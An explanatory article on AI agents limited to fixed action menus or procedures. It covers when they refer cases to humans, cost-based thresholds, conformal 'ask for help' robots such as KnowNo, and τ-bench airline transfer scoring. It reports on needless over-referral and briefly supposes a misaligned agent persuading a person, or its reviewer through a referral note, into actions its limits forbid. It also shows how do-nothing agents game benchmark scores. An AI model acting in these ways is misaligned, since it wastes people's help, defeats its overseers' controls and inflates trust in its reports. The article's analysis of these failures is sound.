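# AI agents limited to fixed procedures and trained to escalate everything else

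## What the design is and how a referral is judged right or wrong

An AI agent is an AI model that can take actions through tools, such as a database query or a payment system, as well as answer in text. Some agents may choose only from a fixed list of actions (an action menu) or must follow a standard operating procedure (SOP), a written sequence of steps and conditions for handling a known kind of case. The agent must hand anything the menu or procedure doesn't cover to a human or a stronger system, which engineers call escalation or referral. Developers of such an agent must work out how to train it to refer neither too much nor too little, how to measure whether it does so, and how much less useful work it does because of the restriction.

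For example, an online shop's refund agent might have four permitted actions: looking up an order, refunding up to $100 within 30 days of delivery, offering store credit on the same terms, and sending the customer a message built from templates. It can also "refer" a conversation, which passes it to an employee (the reviewer) with a short note. If a customer returns a $40 kettle on day 12, the agent refunds the money within seconds. If the customer wants the refund on a different bank card because the old one was stolen, the agent refers the conversation to the reviewer.

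Designs of roughly this kind are common. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combined a survey of deployed agents with 20 case studies, found that 16 of the 20 used workflows in which people had set the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance agent, for example, completes each step by itself but always looks up coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one of the 20 let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated test environment. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a human had to step in. Fourteen of the 20 teams used models as they came from the developer, so prompts and surrounding software had to produce the referrals in those products, without any training for the purpose.

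### Why restrict an agent, and where the limit can sit

The practitioners in those interviews mostly wanted control and reliability. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), likewise recommends SOPs for agents because they make behaviour more consistent and predictable. It distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides the steps for itself. The refund agent has a small action-space but some autonomy, because it still decides whether to offer credit before cash, which a written procedure would also settle.

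A short list of fixed procedures also makes an agent easy to audit. An auditor can find every refund in the log and compare it with the order's date and amount. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) scored its tests of a support agent this way, using the recorded tool calls and their results, without a second language model as judge.

Fixed procedures also limit harm. The refund agent may misread a policy, a customer may trick it, or it may be misaligned, meaning that training gave it aims its developer did not intend. In each case it can lose at most $100 on one order, and it cannot delete the customer database because it has no action that does so. The shop gets this protection without having to find out which of these faults the model has. But the limit applies to each order separately, so a fault repeated across ten thousand orders could cost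 the shop up to $1 million.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes two drawbacks of restricting what an agent can do. Restrictions make the agent less useful, and a deployer has to weigh that loss against the risk avoided. Hard-coded limits may also weaken as agents grow more capable, because an agent can get someone else to carry out a forbidden action, for instance by sending a permitted email that persuades a person to do it. This is a reason to give the refund agent templates instead of free text. The note attached to a referral could persuade the reviewer in the same way, and the reviewer should read it with that in mind.

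The limit can be set in any of three places. The firmest option is to give the agent only the tools its procedures need, so it has no others to misuse. IMDA prefers this to a prompt that tells an agent not to use a tool. The tool's inputs matter as much as its presence, because a refund tool that accepts any amount doesn't enforce the $100 limit, even if the agent has no other tools.

A separate program can instead check each action before it takes effect. This helps with rules about order, which a list of tools cannot express. *MENTOR* (2026) translates a written manual into linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "no refund before an identity check", and tests every proposed tool call against those statements. Blocking alone worked badly in its experiments, because an agent that was refused without being shown a compliant next step could keep attempting blocked calls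 until it failed the task. "Refer" is useful here because the checker can always allow it. IMDA adds that the system should deny an action by default if it is of a new kind that no approval policy covers, or if the human supervisors are out of reach.

The weakest design only instructs the model. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) put standard operating procedures for machines into an agent's prompt. In situations the procedures did not cover, the agent usually used common sense to produce commands, which were not always accurate. A referral rule is meant to prevent this, although nothing suggests that the prompt offered referral as an option. An agent that knows the rule may still not follow it. In the refund tests of *Progressive Skill Discovery*, the policy required the agent to offer an extension, then a credit, before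 a refund. Agents retrieved the current policy in 89 of 90 trials but succeeded from end to end in 53.

Most real systems will need a mixture of rules enforced by a program and instructions given to the model, because fixed rules cannot express every condition. A program can compare a date with a 30-day limit, but the model has to judge whether a photograph shows a manufacturing fault, and the shop may have only an instruction to guide that judgment.

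### Two reasons to refer

Suppose a customer sends a photograph of a stained dress on day 9. The menu covers damaged goods, but the agent cannot tell whether the stain was there on delivery. The agent has permission to act but may well get it wrong, which makes this a low-confidence case.

Now suppose a customer asks to return a kettle on day 34, having spent two weeks in hospital. The agent estimates a 97% chance that an employee would approve the refund, and that estimate may be accurate. The agent still has to refer the request, however confident it is, because no listed action covers day 34 and the case is therefore out of scope. The shop leaves exceptions to its staff, perhaps because exceptions set precedents or because someone has to answer for them.

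The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia makes the same distinction in its list of the risks of agents. It separates erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment on the wrong date, from unauthorised ones, such as acting without the human approval that a procedure demands. The distinction is easy to lose when writing code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists low confidence and "outside defined scope" as separate triggers for escalation, but its formula tests only the probability of success, whether the action is irreversible, and whether it exceeds a spending limit, and leaves out scope. An agent that used the formula alone would pay the refund on day 34, so long as the refund counted as reversible.

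Research on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, has a similar pair of ideas. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right answer in some region of its inputs, from novelty rejection, where an input is too unlike anything in the training data. The stained dress fits ambiguity well, because the photograph lacks the fact that would settle the matter and more training data would not supply it. Novelty matches scope less closely. The agent lacks permission to handle a late return, but the request is among the most familiar a shop receives, and the agent may have seen thousands in training.

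A confidence score is a poor detector even of true novelty. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that most models that learn only the relation between inputs and answers hold no information about how usual an input is. It therefore makes sense to run two checks: a filter before the model that compares the request with the written rules, and a test of the model's confidence once it has chosen an action. Designers can instead build "refer" into the model as one more output, as in the refund agent. Training can then improve acting and referring together, but Hendrickx and colleagues note that the two components become indistinguishable inside the model. A log entry of "refer" won't show which reason applied unless the agent also has to record one.

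### Four outcomes

A case needs a referral if it is out of scope or if the agent would have handled it wrongly. The agent either refers a case or acts on it, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below describe an invented month of 1,000 requests.

| | Referral needed | Referral not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent referred | Needed referral: 120 | Over-referral: 80 |
| Agent acted | Under-referral: 30 | Acted rightly: 770 |

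Referral precision is the share of referrals that were needed, here 120 of 200, or 60%. Referral recall is the share of needed referrals that the agent made, here 120 of 150, or 80%. Either number alone is easy to manipulate. For example, an agent that refers every request has perfect recall but a precision of 15%. A refund on day 34 that the agent doesn't refer counts as an under-referral even if the manager would have granted it, because the agent had no authority to decide.

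Hendrickx and colleagues also describe a combined score, the share of cases in which the system either acted correctly or referred something it would have got wrong. The refund agent scores 89% if out-of-scope cases count as needing a referral. An agent that never referred anything would score 85%, almost as high, because the measure treats a needless referral and a wrong refund as equally bad.

Over-referrals are hard to count because the tester has to know what the agent would have done if it hadn't referred the case. In *Act or Escalate*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) solve this by having the model commit to an answer before asking it whether to implement that answer or escalate.

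Calibration is a property of the agent's estimates, so the table cannot show it. An agent is calibrated if its stated chances of success match its record, so that cases it rates 80% likely to go right do so 80% of the time. The calculation that follows requires calibration, but calibration alone doesn't enable an agent to choose which cases to refer. If 90% of an agent's actions are right and it assigns 90% to every case, it is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates give it no basis for referring one case rather than another.

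### The escalation threshold

How sure should the agent be before it acts on a case within its scope? DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the answer from two costs. A referral costs c_l, the reviewer's labour. A wrong action costs c_w, which is larger, and a correct action costs nothing. Let p be the probability that the intended action is right. Referring then costs c_l for certain, while acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. Referring is the cheaper choice when

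c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

and dividing by c_w and rearranging gives

p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If an employee's time costs the shop $4 per referral and a wrong action costs $20, the threshold is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. At p = 0.9, acting has an expected cost of $2, so the agent should act. At p = 0.7, the expected cost of acting rises to $6, so the agent should refer. At exactly 0.8, both choices have an expected cost of $4.

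The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a referral and the cost of a wrong action. If a wrong action cost $200, the threshold would rise to 0.98; if a referral cost $10 and a wrong action $20, it would fall to 0.5. A backlog of referrals can make each new one more costly. The calculation doesn't depend on the model, but models have implicit thresholds of their own, which differ widely.

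The same costs give a better comparison than the combined score did. At $4 for each referral and $20 for each under-referral, and assuming the reviewer always decides correctly, the month in the table costs $1,400. Referring nothing would have cost $3,000, and referring everything would have cost $4,000.

The threshold also affects how to interpret referral precision. Suppose a calibrated agent refers ten cases in which it is 70% confident. Each referral was the choice with the lower expected loss, but on average the agent would have been right in seven of the cases, and the table would count those seven as over-referrals. With a threshold of 0.8, an agent that always follows the rule correctly could have a precision barely above 20% on its low-confidence referrals. The 60% in the table is therefore not evidence of too much caution. A tester who knows the true probabilities can avoid this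 problem by scoring each decision against the threshold, regardless of the outcome.

All this assumes that the agent estimates p accurately. Suppose its estimate is always too high by 0.1. The agent refers when p + 0.1 < 0.8, so it refers only when p is below 0.7. A case with a true chance of 0.72 looks like 0.82, so the agent acts, at an expected cost of $5.60 where a referral would have cost $4. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove more generally that a constant bias of μ moves the effective threshold to 1 − c_l/c_w − μ, and that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. An agent that underrates itself by 0.1 refers a case with a true chance of 0.88, paying $4 where acting would have had an expected cost of $2.40. Each mistake wastes $1.60, but an employee will see the needless referral, while the wrong refund may go unnoticed until someone reconciles the accounts.

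An error in the estimate matters only if it moves a case across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. If the bias were steady, the shop could cancel it by setting the nominal threshold at 0.9. A bias that differed between damaged goods and late parcels would need a separate correction for each.

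### The reject option and learning to defer

The calculation is much older than language models. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the optimum rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input, and related its error rate to its rejection rate. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs a constant c, the system should answer only when it is more than 1 − c sure. For the refund agent, c is $4/$20, or 0.2. Researchers call the ability to decline the reject option. It doesn't account for who receives the rejected case, and Madras, Pitassi and Zemel argued in *Predict Responsibly* (2017) that this is a mistake when the receiver is fallible. Their example is a model that is bad at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma and passes those cases to a doctor who is even worse at it. Their method, learning to defer, trains the model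 on the errors of the whole system, including the doctor's. They showed that the reject option is the special case in which the receiver's loss is constant. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) gave a training objective for problems with many categories. Its ideal solution is to defer exactly when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right. The method needs only one extra output, for deferral, and trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, so a model of limited capacity can concentrate on the cases the expert handles badly.

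If the reviewer gets a fraction q of such cases wrong, a referral costs c_l + q × c_w, and the refund agent's threshold becomes 1 − q − c_l/c_w. With one error in ten, the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.7, so the agent should keep some cases it would otherwise have referred. This reasoning holds only inside the menu, because learning to defer compares accuracy and cost but doesn't consider whether the agent is permitted to decide. If the agent judged day-34 requests better than the employees did, an agent following that method would keep them. The restricted agent must still refer them, so the shop would make somewhat worse decisions on late returns.

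## Household robots that choose from listed options and ask when unsure

A household robot can perform only the movements it has learned, so it has an action menu even if nobody wants to restrict it. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn, Brohan and colleagues described SayCan, which used a large language model to choose among such movements. The Google team listed 551 skills for a one-armed kitchen robot, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge", and used the ones that worked best.

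At each step, the language model estimates the probability that each skill description is the right next step for the user's instruction. A second model uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the robot would complete the skill from its current position. SayCan multiplies the two numbers, and the robot performs the skill with the highest product. The program adds that skill to the prompt and repeats the process until the option with the highest product is "done". For example, suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. Using invented numbers, "pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for success, a product of 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, a product of 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge.

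Ahn and colleagues tested the robot on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct and 74% of the tasks completed. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the second model, only 67% of plans in the mock kitchen were correct. Skills were easy to add to the list, but adding them did not by itself make the robot much more capable. After the team added skills for drawers, SayCan planned all 21 new requests correctly, but failed movements kept the robot from completing more than a third of them.

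SayCan has no way to ask a question. It chooses the skill whose scores have the highest product, even if that product is very low or barely above the next one. If a user asks for "the drink" and there are two on the counter, the robot brings one of them. It also can't report that no skill fits the request, because "done" is the only entry on its list that isn't a movement.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

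Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, added the missing step with a system called KnowNo. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four different candidate actions. A program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It then prompts the model for the correct letter and reads the probability the model gives each one. Unlike SayCan's list, this one is new for each scene, and the fifth choice covers any action the model left out.

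KnowNo scores letters instead of whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length, so a long correct action can score below a short wrong one. In one simulated test, the robot asked for help in every scene when KnowNo scored whole sentences and in 79% of scenes when it scored letters.

The robot still needs a rule for how probable an option must be to count as plausible. KnowNo takes its rule from conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers containing the right one at a chosen rate. The developers first collect N calibration scenes and mark the correct option in each. Ren and colleagues used 400, which took about an hour and a half to label for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. Each scene gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, so a high score means that the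 model did badly. The developers choose an acceptable error rate ε and compute

q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest of the N scores,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In a new scene, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q̂. If exactly one action remains, the robot performs it. If several options remain, it shows them to a person, who picks one, or supplies the right action if the answer is "not listed". The person stops the robot if the right answer is missing from the set.

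In an example with invented scores, nine calibration scenes have scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, and the developers accept an error rate of 20%. Since (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.70, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

- A user says "put the bowl in the microwave". The model gives 0.48 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal bowl, and 0.17 in total to the other three options. Two options pass, so the robot asks which bowl.
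- A user says "bring me the Coke". The model gives 0.86 to the Coke, 0.11 to the Pepsi and 0.01 to each of the rest. Only the Coke passes, so the robot fetches it.

If the developers accept an error rate of only 10%, the formula selects the ninth score, 0.90, and the threshold drops to 0.10. The Pepsi now passes too, so the robot asks about a request that was already clear. At 5%, the formula requires a tenth score, but there are only nine, so the robot has to keep all five options every time. Avoiding this at a 5% error rate takes at least 19 calibration scenes.

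The formula works because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are ranked. The robot drops the correct option only if the new score ranks ninth or tenth, which happens two times in ten.

### What the guarantee covers

Ren and colleagues prove that a robot following this procedure completes, on average, at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks if the new scenes come from the same distribution as the calibration scenes, the person answers correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen action. Because the result could still vary with the calibration sample, the team calibrated slightly more strictly, so that 99% of possible samples would give a robot that meets the target. For a 15% target error rate and 400 calibration scenes, that means calibrating to an error rate of roughly 11%.

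The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, which is an advantage over the cost threshold in the refund example, where an overconfident agent causes errors. With a poor model, the correct options get low probabilities in calibration, which lowers the bar, so the robot asks more often. When the team replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5, which was oddly biased toward the letters D and E, the robot still chose correct plans at the target rate but asked in 86% of scenes instead of 67%. The guarantee doesn't limit over-referral, since a robot that asked about everything would satisfy it.

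The guarantee also gives no assurance about any single case. In one kitchen test, a user said "put the soda in the drawer" when there were two sodas and two drawers. The model strongly favoured putting the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot acted without asking, and this happened to be what the user meant. Errors can also concentrate in one type of request. If one request in ten is for something that none of the four written actions covers, a robot with a 15% error allowance could get all of those wrong and still meet its target, provided it handled nearly all the others correctly. "Not listed" is weaker than a rule about scope because the model scores its probability like that of any other option, whereas the refund agent has to refer a day-34 return however confident it is. The guarantee also counts a metal bowl in the microwave and the wrong bag of chips as one error each, so it offers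 no special protection against irreversible mistakes.

Tasks with several steps need a different score, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues score each calibration task as 1 minus the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action at any step. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The robot then uses the same probability threshold at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole task. But a longer task is more likely to include a step where the correct action gets a low probability, so the threshold tends to drop, more options pass it, and the robot asks more often.

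### Results on tables and in a kitchen

The team first simulated an arm that moved blocks and bowls, with instructions that were vague about an object's name, the number of objects or their position. With a target of 85%, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than any of five alternatives:

- Simple Set adds options from the most probable downwards until their probabilities sum to the target.
- Ensemble Set does the same, but measures how often the model picks each option over 20 differently worded prompts.
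- Prompt Set asks the model to write out the plausible options itself.
- Binary asks the model to label its choice "certain" or "uncertain".
- No Help always performs the most probable option.

KnowNo asked for help in 18% of scenes with vague names, 69% with vague positions and 79% with vague numbers.

Two tests used physical robots. In one, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes, but the model was given only some of those tastes. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched, stored or threw away objects. Some of its instructions were clear, some ambiguous and some potentially dangerous. The team tuned Simple Set so that its plans would be correct as often as KnowNo's, which allowed them to compare how much help each method needed.

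| Test | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% of trials |
| | No Help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | No Help | 62% | 51% | never |

In the kitchen, the robot's plans met the target but its task completion did not, because its movements succeeded only about 86% of the time, whereas the proof assumes they always succeed.

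By a rough estimate, at most 57% of KnowNo's questions in the kitchen trials were necessary. Without help, the robot's first choice was correct in 62% of trials, so about 38% needed a question, and KnowNo asked in 67%. Asking raised the share of correct plans by 25 percentage points, but a user would have had to answer a question for about two in three requests.

### Asking fewer needless questions

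Harder instructions made the problem worse. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 kitchen tasks, each in a clear and an ambiguous version. For example, a robot might be told to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" or just "a mug" when the room has both ceramic and glass mugs. The researchers wanted the robot to ask about personal preferences like this one, but not about common sense, such as whether to wash vegetables before making a salad.

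KnowNo and two related methods mostly either always asked for help or never did, whatever the task type. When the ambiguity was about objects, the options each method kept overlapped by less than 20% with those that were really open. The plain "certain or uncertain" prompt usually did better at including what the user wanted. However, when Ivanova and colleagues ran KnowNo on its original tasks, their results were close to the original ones, with 79% success and help in 80% of cases. They suspect that those tasks were too easy, since each had one step and only three or four objects. The newest models they tested were GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B, so current models may do considerably better.

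One remedy is to improve the model's probabilities before setting the confidence threshold. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) had the model reason about its own uncertainty first. They report that this kept the statistical guarantee with fewer unnecessary questions.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, instead trained the model to leave fewer options in the set. Their simulated robot had a truly fixed menu of six actions: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. A small language model chose one at each step of missions such as "put the yellow ball next to the red key". Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct action. Wang and colleagues added a penalty of roughly

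λ × (p_rival − δ),

where p_rival is the probability of the strongest wrong action, δ is the conformal bar, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty applies only when the correct action and its rival are both above the bar. While the correct action is still below it, the model gets no reward for narrowing the set, so it learns to be right before it learns to be decisive. The team recalculated δ at intervals, because the bar moves as the model changes.

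With a target of 95%, the untrained model had to ask at every step. Ordinary fine-tuning cut this to 12.7% of steps, and adding the penalty cut it to 9.7%. The penalty also raised the share of missions that needed no questions from 41.2% to 49.8%. Both trained models produced correct plans in 98.7% of missions. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the model better at the task, and the penalty added a smaller gain.

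### When the robot lacks the skill

KnowNo can ask which hole a user wants a peg in, but it can't tell whether the robot is able to put it there. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) replaces the written candidate actions with movements the robot might make. The robot's control model proposes ten movements, a second model predicts how each would turn out, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes. The same model then judges which outcomes fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra choice. Conformal prediction turns its probabilities into a set of options, as in KnowNo.

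If the set contains only one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user what they meant. If it contains only "none of the above", a person takes over the controls and corrects the movement, and the robot later trains on the correction. Unlike KnowNo, this method distinguishes questions, which take a person little effort, from interventions, which take much more. "None of the above" means the robot can't do the task, whether or not it has permission.

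Yuan and colleagues had a robot arm put a cup into one of two bins, with 20 clear instructions and 20 ambiguous ones. A similar system without calibration or questions succeeded on 80% of the clear instructions and 50% of the ambiguous ones. Calibrated sets and questions raised these rates to 85% and 65%, and training on the corrections raised them to 90% and 80%. People stepped in for about 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will. In a more precise task, inserting a block into a hole, the robot fell slightly short of the 85% target because the predictions were poor when physical contact was involved. The method no longer assumes perfect movements, but its guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes are accurate.

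### Long tasks and changed conditions

Long household tasks are difficult for robot planners even without a referral rule. In *When Robots Do the Chores*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 on planning such tasks. The best systems reached 59% of the individual goals but completed only 16% of the tasks in full. Conformal prediction could still guarantee a high success rate with such a planner, but only if a person made many of the decisions. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a way to reduce requests for human help in teams of robots. When one robot's prediction set contains several options, the system first tries planning for the robots in a different order, and it asks a human operator only if this happens repeatedly.

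Changed conditions are a more basic problem, because the argument about ranks fails if the new scenes come from a different distribution from the calibration scenes. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that the guarantee can weaken more as the robot's errors in use differ more from its errors in calibration. A change that doesn't affect the errors, such as starting farther from the obstacles, does little harm.

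The measured effects of moving to a new setting vary a lot. Wang and colleagues moved their robot to a smaller grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, and kept the old threshold. It still produced correct plans in 98.1% of 80 missions and asked for help at only 6% of steps. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025), which translates instructions into temporal logic, also performed reasonably well on unfamiliar instructions, although its guarantee no longer applied. The result was worse in one test outside robotics. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) set a threshold on arithmetic problems to keep the risk of approving faulty reasoning at 5%, but the risk on school word problems was 14.8%. A developer can't know in advance which result a new kitchen will resemble, and restoring the guarantee requires labelling new scenes there.

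Newer robots often run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, without written options to choose from. Researchers have therefore moved from sets of options to detectors that warn of failure. *INSIGHT* (2025) trains a small model to predict, from the probabilities behind each command, whether the robot should ask for help at that step. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates its detector on deliberately altered scenes, which makes it more reliable when conditions change.

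Guarantees for these detectors are still hard to obtain on real robots. In the robot experiments of *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), each run had only 12 to 14 successful attempts for calibration. In most runs, that was too few to certify any target for catching failures early while limiting false alarms. The failure rate on unfamiliar tasks can also differ from the rate in calibration, which further weakens the guarantee. Updating the estimated rate as the robot works might help, but the updates would rely on failures that happen in someone's home.

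## The airline agent that must transfer only what it cannot handle

Like a household robot, a customer-service agent can ask questions of the person who gave the instruction. But a customer can't give it permission to break the company's rules, so it has to transfer some conversations to an employee. The airline part of τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models), is a common test of this. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the airline and retail tasks and added tasks for a telecoms company.

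The agent serves customers of a fictional airline whose database holds 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent has six tools that read the database, for example to find a reservation or search for flights. Six others update the database by booking or cancelling a trip, changing its flights, passengers or baggage, or issuing a travel certificate as compensation. Another tool transfers the customer to a human. The agent's prompt contains a policy document in ordinary prose, including rules on who may cancel and what a delayed passenger can receive.

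A second language model plays the customer. Its script gives a goal, some facts and some limits, such as the most the customer will pay, and the agent has to find these out in conversation. Some customers lie, such as one who falsely claims to be a gold member. The model playing the customer also makes mistakes, so a failed task isn't always the agent's fault. Barres and colleagues report an error rate of 40% for the simulated customer in τ-bench's retail tasks, with critical errors in 12%.

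The agent must refuse requests that break the policy, and must transfer a customer "if and only if" the request is beyond the scope of its actions. It therefore makes an error if it fails to transfer a request beyond that scope or transfers one within it.

### Acting, refusing and transferring

Suppose a passenger with an economy ticket wants to leave at noon instead of eight in the morning. The policy allows passengers to change flights if the origin, destination and type of trip stay the same. The agent finds the reservation and a noon flight, quotes the difference in price, gets the passenger's agreement and makes the change.

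*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) uses Task 38 of the benchmark as an example. In this task, the agent must refuse a customer's request to cancel a trip. The policy allows cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, if the airline cancelled a flight, if the ticket is business class, or if the customer's insurance covers the reason. None of these applies, but the cancellation tool would still work because the booking system doesn't check the conditions. The agent should explain the rule and leave the reservation alone. Transferring the customer would be over-referral, since the policy covers the request and rules it out. The online shop in the earlier example let its staff decide on late returns, but this airline doesn't allow anyone to make an exception.

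The agent would need to transfer a passenger with a lost suitcase, because it has no tool for tracing luggage. The benchmark's own cases are less clear-cut. In Task 13, a traveller has already flown two segments of a basic economy trip and wants the return flight to land in Las Vegas instead of Los Angeles. The agent can't make that change and is expected to transfer the traveller. In Task 45, a basic economy passenger with a family emergency asks for a refund, then a new date, then insurance. The agent can't do any of this either, but it is expected to refuse rather than transfer the passenger.

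Agents understandably confuse the two. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, went through the policy clause by clause and found that the transfer rule leaves unclear whether a request that "cannot be handled" is one the agent is unable to carry out or one it is forbidden to. If forbidden requests count, the agent should transfer the customer in Task 38 too. At a real airline, a needless transfer takes up staff time and gives the customer a second chance to argue, while a wrongful refusal keeps the customer from reaching someone who could have helped.

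### Scoring by the final database

When a conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the reference actions would have produced. In some tasks the agent must also have told the customer a particular fact, such as a price. The program doesn't assess tone or wording, so it doesn't need a second model as judge, and it catches any database change that should not have been made. In one run of Task 27, GPT-5 issued the exact certificate the answer key required but failed because it had also changed the customer's flights, believing the policy required this first.

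The weakness lies in tasks where the right outcome is an unchanged database, because an agent can refuse, transfer the customer or say nothing and still leave the data as they were. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) measured the effect with an agent that did nothing. It passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the roughly 35% that GPT-4o passed in 2024. It passed only 6% of the retail tasks, where most customers need something changed. An agent that output all the data it could find passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because its output happened to include some of the required facts.

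Later versions have the same problem. In the task set that Zhang and colleagues used, 24 of the 50 reference solutions (48%) contain no write. An agent that did nothing would leave the data correct in those tasks, although it would fail any that also required it to state a fact.

An agent that transferred every customer at the first message should also pass about 38% of the original tasks, because a transfer changes no data. An agent loses credit for transferring the passenger who wanted the noon flight, because the expected change is then missing, but not for a transfer in Task 38 or a bare refusal in Task 13. Barres and colleagues included an optional check for particular actions, which could require a transfer, but the official airline scoring in Zhang and colleagues' runs used only the database and the facts told to the customer. A good airline score is therefore weak evidence that an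 agent follows the transfer rule.

The agent that does nothing looks even better when tasks are repeated. The benchmark measures reliability with pass^k, the share of tasks that an agent passes on all k attempts. The agent that does nothing scores 38% for any k. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-235B, an open model, passed 39% of the airline tasks in single runs but only 26% on both of two attempts.

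### Scores since 2024

Newer models do much better than GPT-4o did. GPT-5 passed 60% of the τ²-bench airline tasks in Cao's runs. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports scores between 85.6% and 91.4% for five models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Those are averages over airline, retail and telecoms, so the airline scores alone may be lower.

Comparisons over time are rough, because the tasks and the models playing the customer have changed. The current successor, τ³-bench, has 375 tasks in four domains, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* page, and its developers revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks. Some older results were also invalid. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that one widely available agent program for the airline tasks contained examples from the test. The leaderboard removed that program's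 results from its *TAU-bench Airline* page in December 2025.

The choice of simulated customer can matter as much as the choice of agent. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) has 580 new tasks, 70 of them for an airline, with customers who are anxious, bitter or exasperated. These customers may end the conversation if the agent keeps asking for things it could look up, so asking too much counts as a failure. The best model, GLM-5.3, passed 38.6% of the airline tasks on all three attempts. Across all ten domains, the best average was 32.2% when Qwen3-235B played the customer and 66.5% when GLM-5.2 did.

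### Customers who insist

Wu and colleagues studied what agents do when a customer confidently proposes the wrong remedy. Programmers call this the XY problem, in which someone asks for help with an attempted solution, X, when the real need is Y. The researchers added a mistaken belief to the customer's script in the airline tasks, for instance that an upgrade to business class would solve everything, but kept the task and its correct outcome the same. In the milder version, the customer gives way as soon as the agent objects. In the harder one, a "pedantic" customer insists until the agent explains why the suggestion won't help. The researchers also tried telling the agent to expect such suggestions and to defend its reasoning.

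The table gives the relative fall in each model's airline score, so a fall from 80% to 40% would count as 50%.

| Model | Customer gives way | Customer insists | Customer insists, agent forewarned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 52.4% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.0% | 52.4% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 53.3% | 53.3% | 15.6% |

Most of the damage came from the suggestion itself. Insisting on it added less than five percentage points for any model, and warning the agent beforehand recovered between 45% and 71% of the loss.

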